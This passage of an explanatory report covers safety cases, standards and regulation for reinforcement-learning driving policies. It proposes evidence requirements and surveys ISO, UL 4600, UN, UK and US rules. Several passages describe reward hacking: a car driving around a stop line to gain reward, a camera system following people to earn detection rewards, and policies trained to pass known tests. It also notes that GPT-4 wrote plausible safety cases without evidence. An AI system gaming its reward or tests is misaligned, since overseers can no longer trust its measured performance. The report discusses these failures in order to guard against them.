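The evidence is also much weaker than the claims. The safety case requires the car to avoid collisions at least 96 per cent of the time, but its evidence is mainly four scenarios in which all the cars crossed safely. If these were four independent trials, a policy with a success rate of only 47 per cent would pass all of them about one time in 20. Showing a rate of 96 per cent with the same confidence would take 74 trials without a collision. The tested car can turn left, turn right or go straight, and each of the three others can drive conservatively or aggressively, so the four scenarios cover at most four of 24 combinations, even before counting the cars' speeds. Another requirement, that the car behave as expected in every situation it may encounter, is too vague to test.

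*Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) extends safety cases to systems that take instructions in ordinary language. A passenger might tell such a car to reverse when someone is standing behind it. The paper's method adds two reusable arguments, one that the system rejects dangerous instructions and one that it carries out safe ones. The paper applies the method to SimLingo, a driving model that runs in the CARLA simulator. The safety case names CARLA in the context of its top claim, so it does not cover real roads. The paper also organises hazards around nine manoeuvres, such as overtaking and reversing. This suits a study of instructions, but a list of manoeuvres would not prompt anyone to ask whether the policy had ever tried slowing down beside a parked van.

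*Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Safety and Trustworthiness in Cyber Physical System* proposes another framework, SAFE-RL, and demonstrates it in three applications on small autonomous vehicles. In *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025) argue that conventional safety assurance needs several extensions for AI systems, and that combining these may partly close the gaps. None of these publications offers a complete safety case for a full-sized car with a policy trained by reinforcement learning.

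A well-organised argument can also hide weak evidence. Sivakumar had GPT-4 write safety cases for three systems, and assessors rated the cases moderately to mostly reasonable. If a language model can write a plausible argument for a system it has never tested, reviewers need to focus mostly on the evidence.

### Requirements for a driving policy

AMLAS-RL provides a process but does not specify how much exploration is enough or which rare events to test. The table below lists nine requirements that address failures specific to learned driving policies. The last column shows which parts published safety-case methods already require and which are inferred from the evidence on exploration and rare events. All the numerical criteria are illustrative, and developers would have to derive their own from the risk they are willing to accept.

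| Requirement | Evidence | Example of a pass criterion | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record of exploration | Log of complete manoeuvres tried in each hazardous situation | At least 300 runs of every listed manoeuvre in every listed situation | Training records published, criterion inferred |
| Comparison with safer alternatives | Scripted manoeuvres in the same scenes as the policy | No alternative halves the crash rate while adding less than five seconds | Inferred |
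| Variation across training seeds | Several policies trained with identical settings | All 14 policies meet every requirement | Inferred |
| Rare-event catalogue | Frequency, training exposure and test results for each event | The crash rate summed over all events stays below a set limit | Hazard analysis published, sum inferred |
| Simulator validity | Matching runs in simulation and on a test track | Stopping distances differ by less than 5 per cent | Published, criterion inferred |
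| Reward review | Calculated returns for wanted and unwanted behaviour | No listed violation earns more than the lawful alternative | Recording the reward published, calculation inferred |
| Held-out verification scenarios | Tests by an independent team, hidden from developers | The confidence limit meets the requirement in every category | Published, criterion inferred |
| Runtime monitoring | Deliberately introduced faults and records from the road | The car reaches a safe state in 99 per cent of fault tests | Published idea, criterion inferred |
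| Re-verification after retraining | Repeated tests with new scenarios | No category gets worse by more than a set margin | Published, criterion inferred |

#### Evidence about training

The exploration record should count complete manoeuvres, unlike the Exploration Metric, which counts single actions. The figure of 300 attempts is based on the crash risk that needs to be detected in training. If a manoeuvre leads to a crash once in 100 attempts on average, 300 attempts have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one crash. A risk of one in 2,000 would require about 6,000 attempts for the same chance.

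Developers cannot tell from a full log alone whether the policy learned the right behavior, so they also need to compare it with alternatives that may be safer. They should compare crash rates as well as rewards, because the reward may be wrong. If a scripted alternative such as the slow pass is clearly safer, they would have to retrain the policy or explain why the extra crashes are acceptable.

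Training several policies tests whether the training process is reliable. Suppose one training run in five produces a policy with a dangerous habit. The chance that none of the policies has the habit is about a third with five runs, and less than 5 per cent with 14. Doing 14 runs is practical for a small policy. Training 14 self-play teachers like the one from Rowe and colleagues would take two weeks on eight graphics processors. For the largest models it may be too expensive, and developers would have to rely more on testing the policy they intend to release. Those tests are needed in any case, because good results from 13 other policies can't replace them.

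The reward review can begin before training. In the Tartu experiment, comparing the penalties for driving in the oncoming lane and for crossing the stop line on red would have shown that the car could increase its reward by driving around the line. The review should also consider the reward for doing nothing. In *Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Guarantees for Autonomous Driving* (2019), a collision penalty of 5 points made the car stay at its starting position. With a penalty of 1.5 points, the car moved, but the policy failed its safety target.

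Adding a model-checked restriction on the car's actions solved this problem. The restricted policy had no collisions in 10,000 simulations, but the guaranteed chance of crossing without a collision was only 99.99 per cent. At that rate, a car that made ten such crossings a day could crash about once every three years.

#### Evidence about rare events and the simulator

The rare-event catalogue should combine how often each event occurs with how often the policy then crashes:

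$$\text{crash rate}=\sum_i f_i\,p_i$$

Here $f_i$ is the frequency of event $i$ per kilometre and $p_i$ is the probability that the policy crashes when it occurs. Suppose a pedestrian steps out from behind a vehicle once in 10,000 km and the policy hits one in 10,000 of them. Suppose also that the policy meets a wrong-way car once in a million km and crashes in one in 50 of these encounters. The pedestrians account for one crash in 100 million km and the wrong-way cars for one in 50 million, so the wrong-way cars contribute twice as much risk even though they are 100 times rarer. Developers would also need to add an allowance for events missing from the catalogue.

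Sources for the catalogue include hazard analysis, recorded incidents and adversarial testing. Some entries will have very little real data. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a young child crossing in front of a fast car, which nobody can safely stage. They ask developers to record and explain such gaps.

They also say that a simulator might need its own assurance process, and that developers must identify where it differs from reality and show that the differences don't matter. Small errors can be important. A car at 50 km/h that brakes at 8 m/s² needs 12.1 metres to stop. If the simulator overestimates the car's braking by 10 per cent, the simulated car stops in 11.0 metres. If a pedestrian is 11.5 metres away, the simulated car stops in time, but the real one hits the pedestrian at about 11 km/h.

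The behaviour of other road users is harder to measure on a track than braking is, so developers who use a world model should also test it on recordings that ended in real crashes. A requirement to reproduce at least 90 per cent of such crashes would have ruled out all three models in the Wisconsin study, including the neutral one.

#### Evidence before and after release

Keeping verification scenarios hidden also corrects for luck in choosing a policy. AMLAS-RL lets developers train several candidates and select the one with the best internal results. Suppose ten candidates all have a true success rate of 58 per cent. After 1,000 tests each, the best would score about 60.4 per cent on average and appear to meet a 60 per cent requirement. New trials of that candidate would usually give a result closer to 58 per cent.

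Once the verification team reports a failure, the scenarios that revealed it are no longer hidden from the developers. The delivery vehicle's developers now know that starting near the obstacle can cause failures, and they can train on those starts. The next verification should include those starts and add new difficult situations, such as an unsafe zone between the vehicle and its destination. The team should calculate a confidence interval for each category of situation, because a good overall result can hide a poor result in one category.

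Runtime monitoring addresses hazards that testing missed. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* predicts that practical systems will need mechanisms to constrain or monitor the learned planner. Bragg and Habli recommend *leading indicators*, measurable signs of rising risk before an accident. An indicator is useful only if it leaves enough time to act. Braking from 50 km/h at 4 m/s² takes 3.5 seconds and 24 metres, so an alarm that sounds when a pedestrian steps out 10 metres ahead is too late. Developers could detect the risk weeks earlier from a fleet-wide rise in hard braking beside parked vehicles. The monitor also needs a limit on false alarms.

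Retraining can undo earlier successes, as it did when Guan and Li retrained a whole network on its failures. A test that included only those failures would have shown an improvement. Sivakumar proposes a change impact analysis after each system change to identify which parts of the safety case need revision. For a retrained policy, developers could usually keep the hazard analysis, the measured event frequencies and the tests of an unchanged simulator. They would have to replace the exploration record, the comparison with safer alternatives and every test result that depends on how the policy drives.

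## What standards and regulators require

Technical standards describe what engineers should analyse and document in a safety case, and laws determine who must accept it before a car drives without a human. Standards are usually voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding. As of December 2026, the main standards and international rules apply to learned driving policies, but they give little guidance specific to reinforcement learning.

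### Dangers with and without a malfunction

ISO 26262, from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), is the basic safety standard for electronics in production cars. It addresses hazards caused by malfunctions in electrical or electronic systems, as *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) explains. Engineers rate each hazardous event by its severity, how often the car is in a situation where the event could cause harm, and whether people could still prevent the harm. These ratings determine a safety level from A to D, with D requiring the most rigorous work.

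Suppose a brake failure could kill someone and nobody could prevent the crash. Under ISO 26262, the hazard gets the strictest safety level, ASIL D, if the car is often in situations where the failure would be dangerous, but only ASIL A if it is very rarely in them. The standard therefore requires less work when the situation is rarer, which is reasonable only if engineers know how rare it is.

A car can hit a pedestrian at a crossing where the pavement is hidden from view, even if nothing malfunctions. The brakes work and the computer runs the policy correctly, but the car keeps its speed because the policy never learned to slow down there. ISO 21448 covers this kind of danger under the name "safety of the intended functionality". In its terms, the hidden pavement would be a triggering condition, and the policy's failure to slow down would be a functional insufficiency.

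ISO 21448 classifies scenarios as known or unknown, and as hazardous or harmless. Developers have to reduce the risk from known hazardous scenarios and search for unknown ones until they can argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. The standard also calls for safety work after release. It addresses rare events directly, but developers still have to estimate how much risk remains from scenarios they haven't found.

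Both standards leave gaps for learned policies. *Functional Safety and AI technologies* (Mariani, 2023) lists an annex section of ISO 21448 on the implications of machine learning, but *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (2026) found that neither standard explicitly mentions deep neural networks, which most current driving policies use. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026) describes the two standards as insufficient for cars that do all of the driving in at least some conditions.

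### ISO's guidance for AI in cars

In 2024, ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, to extend both standards to AI. ISO can issue a PAS, or publicly available specification, faster than a full standard. ISO/PAS 8800 covers AI in safety-related systems of series-production road vehicles, except mopeds.

The ISO document describes a life cycle for datasets, from requirements and safety analysis to verification and maintenance. It also covers the choice between virtual and physical testing, the collection of data from cars in use, and the structure of a safety argument. ISO does not set detailed requirements for achieving an acceptably low risk, because the uses of AI vary widely and the technology changes quickly, so each project has to build its own safety argument.

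None of the document's clause or annex headings mentions reinforcement learning, exploration or reward. The document does have a section on deriving safety requirements for supervised learning, and ISO's August 2024 draft includes a model safety argument for that method. A developer can still apply the document to a policy trained by reinforcement learning, because it isn't restricted to particular AI methods. Its dataset guidance suits the imitation stage of training, which uses a fixed collection of recordings. For the reinforcement learning stage, a developer would need something like the training and test plans of AMLAS-RL.

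#### From a sign detector to a driving policy

*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) applies the guidance to a system that detects traffic signs. It starts from how many stop signs the car may miss per 1,000 miles, then accounts for how many signs the car will meet, how many images it will have of each, and how much distance it needs to stop. One resulting requirement is that the system correctly detect a stop sign in 95 per cent of images taken within 80 metres of it.

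At 50 km/h, a car covers 80 metres in about 5.8 seconds. A camera that takes ten images a second would record 58 in that time, so the detector could miss the sign in two of them and still meet the requirement. The other 56 give the car many chances to recognise the sign.

A requirement on average performance would be a poor test of a driving policy, because a policy can have a good average and still fail at every hidden crossing. ISO/PAS 8800 offers some protection, because developers must report any part of the input space where the AI fails its requirements. But they can report failures at hidden crossings only if they have identified these crossings as a separate part of the input space and tested them.

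ISO/PAS 8800 assumes that someone has already converted the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into measurable targets for the AI component. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) argues that such targets don't exist for cars that drive themselves in limited conditions while a human stays ready to take over. The problem is likely to be harder for an end-to-end network, which has no separate sign detector for which engineers could set a target.

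ISO has listed ISO PAS 8800 as due for revision since February 2026. Work on a companion report began in June 2026, and DIN, the German standards body, describes it in *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases*. A worked example of a policy trained by reinforcement learning would be useful in either document.

#### A report that names the problem

The international report ISO/IEC TR 5469, which India adopted as *IS/ISO/IEC TR 5469* (2024), discusses reinforcement learning, but it covers AI in safety functions across all industries, not specifically cars. It illustrates reward hacking with a camera system that earns rewards for detecting people. The system learns to follow people around and may miss critical events elsewhere. Suggested remedies include an independent system that checks whether the AI has really earned its reward.

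The report also notes that enforcing safety requirements during exploration limits what an agent can learn about "unsafe" behaviour, as a shield does. It warns that random exploration is especially dangerous if the agent still controls a real process.

It also cautions against assuming that a human supervisor makes a system safe. In its example, a driver who doesn't realise there is black ice on the road takes over because the car seems to be driving too carefully.

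TR 5469's discussion of rewards and exploration addresses the failures of learned driving policies more directly than any heading in ISO/PAS 8800. But TR 5469 is a technical report, which Nemko Digital describes as guidance, not mandatory requirements. ISO/PAS 8800 adapts the report's ideas on safety properties, testing, development tools and redundancy, a list that doesn't include rewards and exploration.

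### A standard for the safety argument

UL 4600, from the US standards organisation UL, covers the whole safety case for a vehicle that drives without human supervision. The scope of the 2023 edition includes the effects of incomplete or biased training data, inaccurate simulation models, and software updates (UL, 2023). It doesn't mention reinforcement learning, exploration or reward design.

UL 4600 is meant to make developers organise their safety argument and leave out nothing important. It lists topics they must consider, called prompt elements, and states that the lists are incomplete. Nat Beuse, then head of safety at Uber's self-driving division, told Mobility Engineering that "you can't pick up UL 4600 and design a vehicle to it" (*Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*).

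In one of UL's very unusual examples, a car is the first to park in an unmarked farm field, among cows and hay bales. In another, a crowd has spilled into the street at a fire, and injured people are calling for driverless cars to take them to hospital. The developer can exclude such situations from the operational design domain, so that the car doesn't have to handle them, but must then argue that the exclusion is safe.

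A developer may exclude snow, for example, but the forecast can be wrong, so the safety case must explain what the car does if snow starts during a trip. If the car stops in its lane, the developer needs evidence that this will happen rarely enough for the extra risk to be acceptable. Excluding the hidden crossing is hardly practical, since a robotaxi can't avoid every parked van in a city.

UL 4600 doesn't set an acceptable level of risk. It also doesn't cover whether a human can safely supervise the car, so meeting it can't show that a system that relies on an attentive driver is safe.

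| Document | Training data | Unknown dangers | Simulation | Safety argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | No specific guidance | Not its main subject | One way to test for faults | Covers malfunctions |
| ISO 21448 | Annex section on machine learning | Developers must search for them | One way to search for them | Covers dangers without a malfunction |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Dataset life cycle and safety analysis | Extends ISO 21448 to AI | Compares virtual and physical tests | Covers the AI system |
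| UL 4600 | Safety case must address errors, gaps and bias | Lists topics to consider, including unstructured situations | Safety case must address errors in the model | Covers the whole vehicle and its support |

*Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* judges ISO/PAS 8800 to be the most comprehensive standard on machine learning but concludes that existing standards do not fully cover the weaknesses of neural networks. The US National Academies also found, in *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), that new standards, regulations and testing methods are needed.

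### The UN rules

In June 2026, a United Nations vehicle forum approved the first global rules for fully automated driving. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), manufacturers must have an audited safety management system covering the driving system's whole life. They must show that the driving system poses no unreasonable risk and drives at least as well as a competent human. They must also prove that their simulators are credible, record safety-relevant data, and monitor and report how their cars perform on the road. The competent-driver benchmark appears stricter than the average human crash rate but is harder to measure.

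The forum approved two documents because countries regulate cars in different ways. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that use *type approval*, in which a government authority approves a vehicle design before sale. It covers cars, buses, lorries and some light vehicles. The other document, a Global Technical Regulation, is also open to countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises its main requirements as safety management, a safety case, monitoring after release, and tests in simulation, on tracks and on roads.

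Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. On 30 July, the United Nations (2026) issued a notice giving countries six months to object. The regulation counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object, so it will probably take effect at the end of January 2027. UN News had expected the rules to take effect about a month after the vote.

The UN rules rely more on the safety management system, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests, as Japan's representative explained in a session report reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). CLEPA, the European association of car suppliers, describes the rules as technology-neutral in *Automated driving moves closer to deployment as UN adopts global safety framework* (2026). A policy trained by reinforcement learning therefore has to meet the same general requirements as one engineers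 wrote by hand.

### Who decides in each country

Under type approval, the authority that grants the approval audits the manufacturer and reviews its safety case, and other participating countries recognise the result. At a UN session in January 2026, Switzerland asked whether authorities that receive an approval from elsewhere also need the required expertise. The British representative answered that only the authority granting the approval does. Much therefore depends on that authority's ability to judge the evidence, because if its reviewers don't ask how the policy explored, reviewers in other countries may have no opportunity to ask.

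The European Union has had its own approval rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022. EU law also incorporates UN vehicle regulations, either as requirements or as alternatives to the EU's own rules (European Commission, 2025). UN Regulation No. 185 could therefore be used in EU type approval once it is in force.

China's representative told the January session that China was preparing a national regulation based on the draft global text, with additional and more detailed provisions. Manufacturers that sell in both Europe and China may therefore need more than one set of evidence.

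Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 lets the government authorise a vehicle only if it can drive itself safely and legally. The Act requires safety principles that aim for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". A company takes legal responsibility for how the vehicle drives. Withholding safety information or giving false information can be a crime, which matters for a safety case because the developer usually has most of the evidence. As of June 2025, the government planned to implement the Act fully in the second half of 2027.

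The United States has no equivalent federal approval. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles as meeting federal safety standards, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can investigate defects and order recalls. Most of these standards concern equipment such as brakes, mirrors and airbags. If a vehicle without a steering wheel can't meet a standard written for human drivers, its manufacturer can request an exemption. Neither certification nor such an exemption shows that the policy has learned to drive safely.

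States decide whether and how driverless cars may operate on their roads. California requires permits from its Department of Motor Vehicles for testing and deployment, and a separate permit from its Public Utilities Commission to carry passengers commercially. Texas has also moved towards licensing.

The federal position may change. In January, the US representative said the country intended to publish the draft global regulation for public comment. *Robotaxis Need Clear Rules* (Tsipursky, 2026) reports that NHTSA announced in July that it was speeding up work on the first federal performance standards for automated vehicles.

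### When a new policy replaces the approved one

A retrained policy can drive differently even though the car looks the same. Under an earlier UN regulation on software updates, No. 156, the manufacturer must assess whether an update affects an approved system and, if it does, go back to the approval authority. That assessment can easily be wrong if the manufacturer tests only what the update was meant to improve, because retraining can undo earlier successes, as Guan and Li found.

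The standards also address changes after release. ISO/PAS 8800 has a section on retraining, revalidation, reapproval and redeployment, and UL 4600 requires a safety case to cover updates as part of the life cycle. This alone does not establish how many tests a developer has to repeat. Requiring a full new review for every update would protect against unexpected changes but could delay the repair of a known danger.

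In the United States, a manufacturer can generally send a retrained policy to its cars without NHTSA's prior approval. It remains responsible for the result, and NHTSA can act if the new version has a safety defect. Manufacturers can therefore repair faults faster than if they had to wait for approval, but other road users may encounter a new fault before the regulator does. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act lets the government vary, suspend or withdraw an authorisation after granting it.

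The new UN rules require monitoring, which is meant to catch what these reviews miss. Serious crashes are too rare to show quickly that one policy version is worse than another, so manufacturers also need to record near misses and hard braking for each version.

### Robotaxis and emergency crews

Driverless vehicles can obstruct first responders, a danger that crash statistics largely miss. In June 2026, EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* reported that new rules would require licences, emergency response plans and stronger oversight of driverless fleets, after robotaxis had blocked emergency crews. In July 2026, Tsipursky reports, NHTSA warned of a pattern of driverless vehicles interfering with police and other first responders.

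These events do not show that reinforcement learning was at fault. A learned policy could cause a car to block an ambulance, but so could a signal its sensors missed, an outdated map, a fixed rule requiring it to stop, or a slow response from a remote worker.

A regulator might want evidence beyond a crash rate, because a robotaxi that stops in front of a fire station may avoid every collision and still delay a rescue. The same behaviour could earn a good score in training if the reward penalises collisions but not obstruction.

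Tsipursky argues that federal standards should require manufacturers to list situations in which normal driving rules may conflict with emergency directions or temporary road conditions. Manufacturers would then have to demonstrate how the car responds in each situation and when its confidence drops. The proposal would also limit what remote helpers can authorise and require a record of their actions. Developers could add these situations to their rare-event catalogues, though a car that is confident in a wrong decision would not detect that it needed help.

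### Fixed tests or a safety case

Regulators can require every car to pass the same tests, or they can ask each developer to argue that its own car is safe. The UN rules lean towards the second approach. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the international law firm Sidley, emphasises that the rules rely on a safety case instead of a single performance threshold.

Supporters of safety cases point out that automated vehicles differ in their sensors, software and operating conditions, so one set of tests can't fit them all. CLEPA welcomes rules that don't tie suppliers to one technical solution. A fixed test also covers few situations, and even in those, a policy that hits one in 100 pedestrians who step out could easily complete 100 test crossings without a collision.

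Fixed tests have a particular weakness with reinforcement learning, because developers who know the scenarios and the scoring formula can train the policy on both, as some already do with PDMS. The policy may then learn to pass the test without learning the wider skill the test was supposed to measure.

But a safety case also has weaknesses. The developer chooses much of the evidence and usually understands the system better than the reviewer. UL 4600 doesn't set an acceptable level of risk, so two companies could follow it and accept very different crash rates. An argument can also sound convincing without good evidence, as the safety cases written by GPT-4 showed. With a common test, the public can at least compare two cars, and a regulator has a clear reason to reject one that fails.

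The UN rules already combine a safety case with simulated, track and road tests. For learned policies, the strongest version of this approach would let the authority choose test scenarios that the developer hasn't seen. An examiner could place a van beside a crossing and vary the van's position, the car's speed and the moment when a dummy steps out. This could show that the policy doesn't slow down, but not whether it ever tried passing more slowly during training, so the authority would also need the exploration record.

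The motoring and motorsport federation FIA, in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), describes the UN rules as the start of an evolving framework, not a definitive validation of the technology. Regulators are still working out how to apply the rules. *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* pairs the legal text with explanations and examples, including for simulator credibility, and a revised version came before a UN working group in September 2026. Regulators could use this guidance to request exploration records, reviews of the reward function and repeated tests after retraining, without a separate law for reinforcement learning.
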